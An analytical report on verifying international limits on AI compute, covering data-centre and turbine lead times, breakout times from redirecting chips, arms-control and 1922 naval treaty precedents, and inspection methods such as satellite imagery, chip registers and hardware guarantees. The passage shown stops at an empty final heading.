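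Memory is currently the tightest constraint on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects this to fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. China's slowest step in adding compute is therefore expanding its memory factories, which satellite images of data centres don't show.

Estimates for Chinese sites are also less certain, because Epoch AI has to guess which chips they contain. On 6 November 2026, it cut its estimate for Huawei's other large campus, at Wuhu, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, but barely changed its estimate of the site's power (*AI data centers updates*).

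### From an order to a finished training run

Power, building and chips can all proceed at once, so the total time is

longest of (power, building, chips) + start-up + training run

Suppose a developer wants 278,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 2's first cluster, and plans a first run of 10^27 FLOP. Together the chips do about 1.1 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s, at 4 × 10^14 each, so the run takes 104 days, or 3.4 months. The table allows three months for start-up, based on Abilene, where Oracle began delivering racks for the first building in June 2025 and the building was fully operational in late September.

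| Months | Grid power, new building | Small turbines on site, new building | Existing building, equipment in hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 48 | 18–36 | |
| Building | 18–24 | 18–24 | |
| Longer of the two | 48 | 18–36 | 8, including start-up |
| Start-up | 3 | 3 | |
| Training run | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Total | about 54 | about 24–42 | about 11 |

The first two columns combine US averages, and the last is based on Colossus 2. All three assume the chips arrive no later than the power. For a Chinese developer, the table would have to start with chips.

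In the first column, constructing the building faster saves no time, because it would stand empty until the power came. A tent that goes up in six months helps only if the developer has its own turbines and they arrive as quickly. That is why developers have worked so hard to bypass the grid. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will use their own gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

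### Which orders give early warning

A government looking for signs of a build-up should start with whatever a builder has to order first. The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted large radars for the same reason, since they took years to build.

| Item | Lead time | Way round it | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large gas turbines | Over 5 years | Smaller turbines, fuel cells | Demand for power, for any purpose |
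| Grid connection | 4 years on average | Generation on site | Place and size |
| Large transformers | 2.5–4 years | Reserved factory slots, refurbished units | Demand for power, for any purpose |
| Memory and packaging plants | About 2 years | Stockpiled or smuggled chips | Total future compute, but not where it will go |
| Building shell | 18–24 months | Former factories, tents | Place and size |
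| Chips | About 3 months from sale to use | Stockpiles | Compute that is about to come into service |

Turbine orders come earliest. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). GE Vernova has an order for almost 8 gigawatts of turbines for one SoftBank site in Ohio. Most deliveries are due in 2028 or later, but the company has already collected more than half of the price. Its public statements give at least a year's notice of the project.

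But a turbine order may not be for a data centre. Noble points out that some buyers want turbines for ordinary power stations, and others buy them as a precaution. Developers also buy factory slots before choosing a site, so an order may not show where the turbine will go. Later signs are more specific. A row of large coolers outside a building is good evidence of an AI data centre, but by then it may be only a few months from operation.

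Stockpiles weaken all these signs. A party that already has turbines, transformers and chips in storage when a limit takes effect has finished the slow part, obtaining the equipment, and won't need to place new orders that a monitor could detect. A limit on construction would therefore need to make parties declare uninstalled equipment from the start. For China, a monitor would learn more from the output of memory and AI chips than from orders for power equipment.

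### Can a builder buy its way past the queue?

These waits describe ordinary customers, and AI companies may build faster. xAI cut a lead time of 24 months to 122 days, and Meta expects to replace a building that takes two years to construct with one that takes six months. If lead times keep falling like this, a limit on construction gives the other side little warning.

Three large data center projects have fallen behind Epoch AI's forecasts, despite very large budgets and strong reasons to hurry. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of total power (including cooling) at 1 to 3.6 years. It forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 gigawatt in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Colossus 2 had 490 MW of IT power in April and 946 MW in mid-June. Assuming a typical allowance for cooling, it reached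 1 gigawatt of total power between those dates, taking 13 to 16 months instead of the 12 that xAI had projected. Abilene reached 1 gigawatt around November, some 29 months after clearing began. Epoch had expected Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, but it is now due in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

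Epoch forecast that Colossus 2 would have a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site has passed that. It is still the fastest build of its size, so Epoch was right about how much compute xAI could add in a year, though the date it forecast was a little early.

Turbine prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, and the wait is still about five years. Paying more moves a buyer up the queue but doesn't shorten it, at least until new factories open. Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027. GE Vernova plans to reach an output of 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, but its chief executive expects that by the end of next year it will have sold everything through 2032. Stargate's sites are taking longer than competitors', even though its developers are building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generation, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate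 Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

The objection holds for one builder but not for the whole industry, and this is only partly reassuring because a cheater would be one builder. A government that decided to break a limit could also requisition turbines and transformers meant for others, which no company can do. The eight months of Colossus 2 are therefore a safer guide to breakout time than the five-year wait for a turbine.

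### Redirecting chips that already serve users

A developer that wants to train on chips already in service doesn't need new turbines or buildings. It moves its users to other data centres or gives them slower service, then loads the training software and data, tests the links between chips and starts the run. For example, the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). But Huawei designed this chip for training as well (Hardwareluxx, *Huawei Ascend 950DT*). By Huawei's speed figures, 160,000 of them equal about 81,000 H100s, so DeepSeek's plan would match Horinger's entire current computing capacity. Whether that capacity counts as inference or training depends on what DeepSeek runs on it.

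Abilene shows how fast a redirected site could train. The site holds 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed used so far, 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, and 40 per cent utilisation, it does

1.019 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s

That speed is for 16-bit numbers. Epoch uses each chip's 8-bit speed, which is about twice as high, because it believes most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers. The table covers both speeds. Its smallest training run is the size of xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is the largest in the copy of Epoch's model list in *Power & grid demand*.

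| Size of run | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 14 days | 7 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 28 days | 14 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 284 days | 143 days |

These times assume that OpenAI gives the whole site to one run, that all the chips can work together, and that nothing serious breaks. They also assume the same utilisation at both precisions, which tends to understate the 8-bit times because chips are harder to keep supplied with data when they compute faster. If only half the site is free, the times double.

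If OpenAI needed two weeks to clear the site and prepare, a run of 10^27 FLOP at the slower speed would finish about six weeks after the decision, compared with 11 months by the fastest construction route above and four and a half years by the ordinary one. The other side in the earlier example needed 90 days to detect a breach and respond, so its response would come after the run had finished.

Inference compute can be hard to redirect to a single large training run, because inference clusters may lack the fast links the run requires and many of the world's chips sit in smaller groups far apart. This matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning spends much of its compute on having the model attempt tasks, which is inference and needs no fast link between distant chips. A developer that took chips away from serving customers would also lose revenue and annoy those customers.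 That might stop a company, but probably not a government that thinks the result of the run will be decisive.

Some operators could start a training run on idle chips without taking any from customers. Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centres use their AI chips at less than 30 per cent of capacity on average, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china* (2026). Idle chips in many separate centres are hard to combine, so most of that spare capacity would not help one big run. Even at Horinger, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take the whole site about a year at 16-bit speed and six months at 8-bit. An American developer can redirect one site and finish in weeks, while a Chinese developer would have to combine several. A freeze on construction would preserve that difference, as Chinese critics of a slowdown fear.

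### What a construction limit leaves free

Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. A ban on new data centres would leave all of these in use, and a tenth of them would equal the 2 million chips in the earlier example.

A ban that spared sites already under construction would also have little effect for its first year or two. The five largest data centres that Epoch tracks, by planned size, are all under construction, and Epoch expects them to reach full size in 2027 or 2028. Work on the Stargate sites had begun by April 2026, and when complete they alone would hold about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. To limit capacity before 2028, the parties would have to stop work on buildings that are half finished and largely paid for.

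Compute can also grow without new buildings. Abilene has 1.2 gigawatts of total power and about 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch projects that Stargate's site in Milam County, Texas, will have 2.5 million with the same power at the end of 2028. The difference comes from newer chips, which an operator could also install in an old building if it upgraded the cooling.

A construction limit could still slow a cheater down. In the earlier example, it would have kept the second 2 million chips out of service, and the response on day 90 would have come in time. But the rival could finish the run in 58 days without new buildings if it replaced its 2 million H100-equivalents with chips that did 2.5 times as much computing on the same power. To prevent that, the parties would have to limit chip installation as well as construction.

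## Why are large programmes hard to stop once money is committed?

Large programmes tend to continue because money, jobs, contracts and reputations depend on them. A limit that stopped work on half-finished data centres would have to overcome this programme momentum, which kept several Cold War weapons programmes going after their original purpose had disappeared. The big exception is the naval treaty of 1922, under which governments scrapped battleships that were more than half built.

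### How momentum builds

Money already spent on a project is a sunk cost, because the builder can't get it back by carrying on. People often carry on anyway, since stopping means admitting the waste. But finishing can also be the sensible choice. Suppose a project costs 100 to build and will be worth 50. Nobody should start it. Once the builder has spent 80, however, another 20 buys something worth 50. In general, a builder does better by finishing when

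V − R > S − K

where V is the value of the finished project, R the cost of completing it, S what the unfinished work would sell for and K the cost of cancelling. With S at 5 and K at 10, finishing leaves this builder 30 better off and stopping leaves it 5 worse off. An agreement would have to be worth at least 35 to it. R shrinks every month, so the price of stopping keeps going up.

Contracts raise K because a supplier that turns away other customers to fill a large order will usually want a deposit, or a promise of payment even if the buyer cancels. GE Vernova had collected more than half the price of SoftBank's turbines years before most of them were due.

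Jobs win a weapons programme support from people who have no interest in the weapon itself. *Ship Shaping* (Carroll 2024) describes how US Navy officers and their allies in Congress got warships classed as public works in a 1933 law, so that unemployment relief money could pay for them. The day after the law passed, President Roosevelt set aside $238 million for 32 ships. A congressman with a shipyard in the district could vote for destroyers as a way to help the unemployed, even though arms makers were unpopular. In a Gallup poll three years later, 82 per cent of Americans supported a ban on making war material for private profit.

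Organisations also come to depend on their programmes, and governments often ask the same organisations whether a programme should continue. Herbert Scoville, who had worked for the CIA and the US arms control agency, complained in a conference paper, *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (Scoville, 1977), that the Navy had started a militarily unsound cruise missile "because they had nothing else to work on".

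### Weapons kept alive as bargaining chips

Scoville complained mainly that arms control talks were leading to new weapons. A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds, or says it is building, to trade away. By 1977, he thought, calling a weapon a bargaining chip had become the most effective way to justify it when its military value was doubtful.

One example was the MIRV, a set of warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target. MIRVs were still being designed in 1968, when American officials began preparing for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. They were meant to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept those defences very small, the Defense Department justified MIRVs as a bargaining chip that would persuade the Soviet Union to ban them. Instead, once the United States had deployed many of them, the Soviet Union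 insisted on having them too. The Vladivostok accord of 1974 allowed each side 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads, when the Soviet Union had none in service.

The cruise missile followed a similar path. The United States had not had a long-range nuclear cruise missile programme since the mid-1950s. Right after the 1972 agreements, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird started one because the agreements didn't forbid it. Henry Kissinger reportedly backed it as a bargaining chip and was surprised when the Pentagon decided to keep it. By 1977 the missile was the biggest obstacle to the next treaty.

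Governments also made concessions at home to win support for arms treaties. President Nixon reportedly agreed to speed up the Trident submarine so that the military chiefs would accept the ABM Treaty. A delay between signing a treaty and its taking effect could also set off a rush. In July 1974 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but only from 31 March 1976. The United States had carried out three such tests in the previous three years. It carried out 15 in the 20 months before the deadline, nine times the earlier rate. If a ceiling on training runs took effect a year after signature, developers would have the same reason to hurry.

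Scoville wanted governments to stop first and negotiate afterwards, which would also give each side a trial halt that it could easily reverse. President Kennedy halted atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 and had a treaty two months later. Nixon ended the biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty followed in 1972. These are rather favourable cases, though. Kennedy could keep testing underground, and did so at a higher rate than before. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme.

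### Does an active programme bring the other side to the table?

Cooper (2025) argues in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* that a government has no reason to accept a limit if it is building and its rival is not. Cooper therefore says the rival should build enough to show that it can keep pace, and offer a treaty at the same time.

The best example of this is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy almost 600 American missiles in Europe from 1983 in response to new Soviet missiles, and offered to negotiate in the meantime. The Soviet Union at first refused, later agreed to talk, and walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. It agreed to return in January 1985. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. American officials who had worked on the talks told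 Cooper that the deployments were essential.

Cooper describes a similar case in missile defence. President Johnson held back money for a system called Nike-X while seeking talks, but in 1967 the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits. The United States then went ahead with MIRVs and a successor to Nike-X, later named Safeguard, and the ABM Treaty followed within five years.

In *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, a review of the same cases for the Arms Control Association, Woolf (2020) doubts that the weapons caused the treaties. Safeguard was a poor signal of American resolve, since it survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. The Soviet Union may have wanted limits anyway because it had its own doubts about the cost and the technology. Soviet negotiators at first walked out over the missiles in Europe, and the talks made real progress only under Mikhail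 Gorbachev, who wanted to reform the Soviet economy. Talks on long-range missiles made no progress while American defence budgets were rising. They took nine years, partly because the negotiators had to invent counting rules for each new American weapon.

The Reagan administration asked Congress to fund the MX, a large American missile, as a bargaining chip, but Woolf finds no evidence that the administration ever planned to give it up. The United States didn't trade the missile away until 1993, by which time the Pentagon had lost interest, and the treaty that covered it never took effect.

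Cooper replies that the Soviet Union agreed to return two months before Gorbachev took power, and that his rise can't explain the 1972 treaty. Both points are fair, but they show only that something other than Gorbachev contributed. Cooper calls the evidence circumstantial, and officials who spent years on a policy are likely to credit that policy with the result.

An active programme can probably help persuade a rival to negotiate, but its owner won't necessarily trade it away. NATO attached an offer and a date to its missiles from the start. MIRVs became a bargaining chip only after they had lost their original purpose, when factories and crews already depended on them. A government that wants to build data centres as leverage would need to say in advance what it would stop and what it wants in return. It would also need a partner with something to lose by waiting. Cooper notes that China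 has refused nuclear talks until it is level with the United States and Russia, and it may take the same view of AI chips.

### Stopping half-built battleships

After the First World War, the United States and Japan were building large new fleets, and Britain was planning its own in response. On 12 November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop these programmes and scrap capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers) totalling 1,878,043 tons, according to the Associated Press (1921).

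| Tons to scrap under the proposal | New ships, when complete | Older ships | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 618,000 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 172,000 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 289,100 | 159,828 | 448,928 |

The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* reported at the time that there were 15 new American ships. The United States had already spent over $330 million on them, and some were 60 to 80 per cent complete. Hughes admitted the loss. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he said that any ship that went ahead would lead a rival to build another, and that no country should have to make the sacrifice alone.

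That argument works by lowering V. A battleship is valuable mainly because the other side has battleships, so when three navies scrap theirs together, each loses much less than it would by scrapping alone. Stopping also saved money, which Britain in particular was short of. Its national debt had been about a quarter of GDP in 1914 and was almost six times as high by 1919, according to *Planning and Profits* (Miller 2015), a study of British naval suppliers.

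The five-power treaty of 6 February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), added France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of replacement capital ships at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons. With a few exceptions, the five powers could not start new capital ships until November 1931. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, and from then each navy had six months to make its surplus ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them.

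The exceptions were mostly for ships close to completion. Hughes had wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, but Japan insisted it was already finished and kept it. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, and both scrapped older ships in exchange. Each power could also turn two unwanted hulls into aircraft carriers. Of its 15 new ships, the United States finished two as battleships, turned two into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and disposed of eleven. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The conversions saved money by using hulls the navies had already paid for, but they also helped to develop the aircraft carrier, which later replaced the battleship.

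### What happened to the yards

British shipbuilders' outstanding naval orders fell by 94 per cent, from nearly £12 million before the conference to £721,000 six months after the signing. Miller found that the Admiralty had known for some time that cancellations were possible but had made little effort to warn the companies. These companies owned armour forges and huge pits for assembling gun mountings, which were useless for building merchant ships. Shipbuilders on the River Clyde could find no profitable use for such capacity (Peebles, *Warship Building on the Clyde*, 1986), and one of them, Beardmore's, failed.

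Along with the treaty, a collapse in demand for merchant ships reduced shipbuilding capacity. In the United States, new contracts for merchant ships fell from 178 to 9 between 1921 and 1928, and 11 of the 25 private yards closed, according to *Ship Building 1921-23*. The loss of capacity made the treaty's limit harder to break, because a navy that wanted to cheat would first have had to find the workers and machinery. In the 18 years to 1941, only two American yards completed a battleship, and each completed one, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Building Major Combatant Ships World War II*.

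Navies shifted their effort to cruisers. Hughes had proposed ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the final treaty limited only the size of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and set no limit on how many could be built. By the mid-1920s Congress had authorised eight, split between public and private yards, according to Columbia University's *The BNY in the Inter-War Era*. The American navy spent the following years developing cruisers of exactly the permitted size. Hughes had left out aircraft because anyone could adapt a commercial plane.

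A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the battleship holiday to 15 years and limited smaller ships too. In 1934 Japan demanded an equal ratio. It gave the required two years' notice that December, left the next conference when the others refused its demand, and was free of all limits from the end of 1936. Within a year it had started building the *Yamato*, which was almost twice the old size limit.

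But none of the three main navies started a battleship outside the exceptions until the end of 1936. The treaty shows that governments can stop a large programme even after spending most of the money. They had unusually good conditions, including a shortage of money, a single buyer for the ships, and construction that took years in full view.

### How much money AI companies have committed

AI companies are spending far more than the United States gave up in 1921. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), though not all of this is for AI. The $330 million given up in 1921 is worth roughly $6 billion at today's prices, about what the four companies spent every three days. The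 same share of the American economy today would be about $140 billion, or two months of their spending.

Analysts expect the same four companies and Oracle to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). Their average forecast for that year has almost tripled since they first made it.

The contracts are larger still. At the end of June, the four companies had committed about $2.3 trillion to leases and equipment purchases that did not yet appear on their balance sheets, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları teknoloji devlerini fiziksel varlık yarışına soktu*. That was more than four times the total a year earlier and equals about three years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. Another count gives only $1.65 trillion even though it includes Oracle, so the two must define these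 commitments differently. Even that exceeds the five companies' recorded debt of about $1.35 trillion.

The four companies will probably borrow more. An analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) expects them to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will bring in. The $1.8 trillion figure looks low, because the plans for 2026 and the forecasts for 2027 already nearly add up to it. A company that borrows to build must keep paying interest even if a treaty leaves the building empty.

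Chips lose value faster than any other part of a programme. If half of the $730 billion for 2026 buys chips and other computing equipment, and this equipment loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it all idle for a year would cost $73 billion before interest. The true loss would probably be higher at first, because each new generation of chips makes the old one less attractive. On the same assumption, a cluster of 100,000 H100s bought for $3 billion would lose $600 million a year, or about $1.6 million a day.

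### What could pause, and at what cost

The cost of a pause depends heavily on which part of the programme it stops. A limit on training doesn't have to leave chips idle, since most of them can be used to serve customers instead.

| Commitment | Cost of a one-year pause | Other uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run in progress | Low: the developer saves the partly trained model and resumes later | The chips can do inference |
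| Installed chips | About a fifth of their price if idle, much less if they serve customers | Inference, scientific computing |
| Chips on order | Penalties, or a loss on resale | Other buyers, unless the limit covers them too |
| Turbines and transformers | Storage, and perhaps a lost place in the queue | Ordinary power stations and grids |
| Half-finished data centre | Interest, rent and idle contractors | Limited, apart from other kinds of computing |
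| Long lease on a finished one | The full rent | Inference, or a new tenant |

Training is the easiest part of a large programme to stop. After its security incidents, OpenAI could pause its largest planned reinforcement learning run without closing any buildings. Half-finished data centres are the hardest to stop because they earn nothing until they open. Power equipment is easy to sell while it is in short supply.

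Investments that lose money may still leave something useful. John Turner, a financial historian quoted by Mint, points out that society went on using the infrastructure built during the railway and dot-com booms. The gun pits on the Clyde were not reused. Computing clusters can be put to other uses, but this flexibility also makes a pause in training less secure than scrapping a battleship, which is permanent. A cluster that has been used for a year to answer customers' questions can go back to training within weeks.

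### Public budgets and private investment

The governments that signed the 1922 naval treaty were also the shipyards' customers, so they could stop the programme by cancelling their own orders, without the companies' agreement. This made the programme easier to stop than one might expect. The US government doesn't buy most AI data centres, so it would have to pass a law or persuade several companies at once, and might have to compensate them.

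A mutual halt also lowers V much less for a cloud company than it did for a navy, so the price of stopping remains high. A warship earned nothing and was worth less once rivals scrapped theirs, while a data centre earns money from customers whether or not China builds one. Unlike a freeze on construction, a limit that permits inference would preserve most of that income.

Unlike public budgets, private funding depends on investors, who can lose confidence. Alphabet's shares fell 7 per cent the day after it raised its spending plan in July. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, which proposes that the United States and China cap new data centre capacity, argues that a slowdown would help every AI company, because revenue could catch up with spending. It acknowledges that share prices would probably fall, but argues for a managed fall now over a worse one after more borrowing.

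The companies haven't behaved as if they agree. After their April results, 劉 reported in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* that they regard investing too little as a greater danger than investing too much. Microsoft cut its plans for 2026 by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. If revenue disappoints, though, some companies may want a way to spend less without falling behind, as the British Treasury did in 1921. An agreement would be easiest to reach then, although companies might cut back without one.

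## What can other parties check, and how soon?

A government or company that wants to spend less on AI without falling behind has to know what its rivals are doing with their chips. Outsiders can already find large data centres and estimate their size, but they can't yet show what the chips inside are computing, which is what a limit on training compute would restrict.

Most proposals start from declarations. Each party reports which AI chips it owns and what it used them for, and the others test the report. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into four questions:

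- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does the party have chips that it didn't declare?

A party that wants to cheat has reason to choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false log 95 per cent of the time and a hidden data centre 40 per cent of the time, it would do better to build the hidden data centre. For a ceiling on FLOP, the second question is mostly addition, so nearly all the difficulty is in the other three.

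Baker and colleagues propose six "layers": security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each alone could in principle be enough to answer all four questions.

### Finding a data centre from outside

A state can photograph another country from orbit without asking permission. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can identify these features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Anyone can buy satellite images, with prices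 starting around $15 per square kilometre. The study compared images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with the companies' announcements and found that the images did not always match the announcements. Other parties can therefore use images to test a declaration, and the images reveal little that the host could have kept secret.

Satellite images don't show the chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to work out from orbit. The Federation of American Scientists study accepts this but argues that images are good enough for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch's experience supports both views. Its power estimates are usually close, but it once misidentified the type of cooler at Microsoft's Fairwater site and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard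 design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch also often can't tell which company is renting a site.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch is a small institute that relies on public sources and focuses on the United States, so an intelligence agency should do considerably better.

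Small sites are the main gap in detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well each detection method works as sites get smaller. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four below that. The difference comes from cooling, because a site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

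Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Researchers estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for a large agency to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do millions of ordinary businesses.

The 10,000-chip figure is based on a single study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

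### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. A developer can spread one training run over many unremarkable-looking sites, but only a few factories make the chips. A register would record each new chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. Inspectors would then visit data centres, count the chips or check a random sample, and leave cameras to show that none had moved.

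A register works best for chips that have not been made yet. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitors could track all new production and that a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today. But monitors would need access to Huawei's suppliers as well as Nvidia's.

Records for older chips are incomplete. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the company that owns them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster in the world.

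Chips could also report their location by answering signals from several servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far a chip can be from each server. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. This method needs no visits and reveals only a chip's general location. However, the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and current chips are not secure enough to protect that key from a determined state.

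In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect armed forces to object to a count of their chips, because the chips' location would tell an enemy what to attack. As one remedy to explore, they suggest inspecting chips and sealing them in containers, which the owner could then move to undisclosed locations. Baker and colleagues are less worried. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and they consider a list of what a country owns much less sensitive than a record of how the country uses it.

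### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far its uranium has been enriched. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that computations leave no such physical trace. An inspector who visits a data centre the day after a forbidden run sees the same chips that were there before it. Monitors therefore have to watch the work while it happens or keep records that they can test later.

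Electricity is the simplest thing to measure. A large training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, but so do climate simulations and financial models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that power readings alone aren't enough to tell them apart. Finer measurements may help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is based on the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew during training, inference and other work, including periods of training disguised as service to customers. That setup is very different from a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips whose owner is trying to mislead the sensors.

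A network tap copies or samples data passing between chips, or in and out of a cluster. One worry is that it would also copy the developer's models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that turns all traffic in and out into hashes, short codes that change if the data change, and timestamps each one. An inspector could later ask the owner to produce declared work that matches the hashes. If the owner can't, the cluster did undeclared work. The gateway is still a schematic design. A tap between individual chips would capture more, but Baker and colleagues warn that engineers would have to redesign the networking hardware to fit one.

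Inspectors can also repeat some of the work. The developer keeps its code, data and intermediate results, the inspectors pick segments of a declared run at random, and a cluster that both sides trust runs those segments again. If the results match, the declaration was probably true. Suppose that a fraction f of the declared segments is false and that re-running a false one always exposes it. The chance of catching at least one in n random samples is

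1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the work is false, checking 28 samples gives about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, just above what deterrence required in the earlier example of a decisive lead. If only a hundredth is false, the same chance requires 288 samples, which is still manageable. The assumption that re-running a sample always exposes false work is weak, because a developer might construct records that reproduce correctly for work it never did. Researchers know some tests for this, but Baker and colleagues list it among the unsolved problems.

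Once inspectors trust the declarations, they can add up the declared chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the time the chips were running, too little time remains for a forbidden run. This "compute accounting" always has a margin of error, because sensors can't measure the number of operations exactly and chips run at varying efficiency.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry answers to users but not the constant updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing any code. These slow links would do less to restrain reinforcement learning, much of which needs no fast links. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 update from the Machine Intelligence Research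 Institute, prefers chips that can do only inference. The inference chips on sale today can still train models, though badly, and a determined state might use them for that.

### Building the check into the hardware

Chips could keep the records themselves, using two existing features. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could log everything the chip does. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other, and produces a signed result. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

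This method gives the most complete view of what a chip did, but the party being checked owns the chips and keeps them in its own building. Baker and colleagues found the security record of such chip features mixed at best. In 2024, researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

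Engineers could instead put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour this design, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The processor would check compliance on the spot and could block a forbidden run before it finished, so enforcement would depend less on a quick response from the other side. Because it would also create a way to switch off another country's data centres, the designers want any change in its rules to need the approval of several parties.

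### What people know

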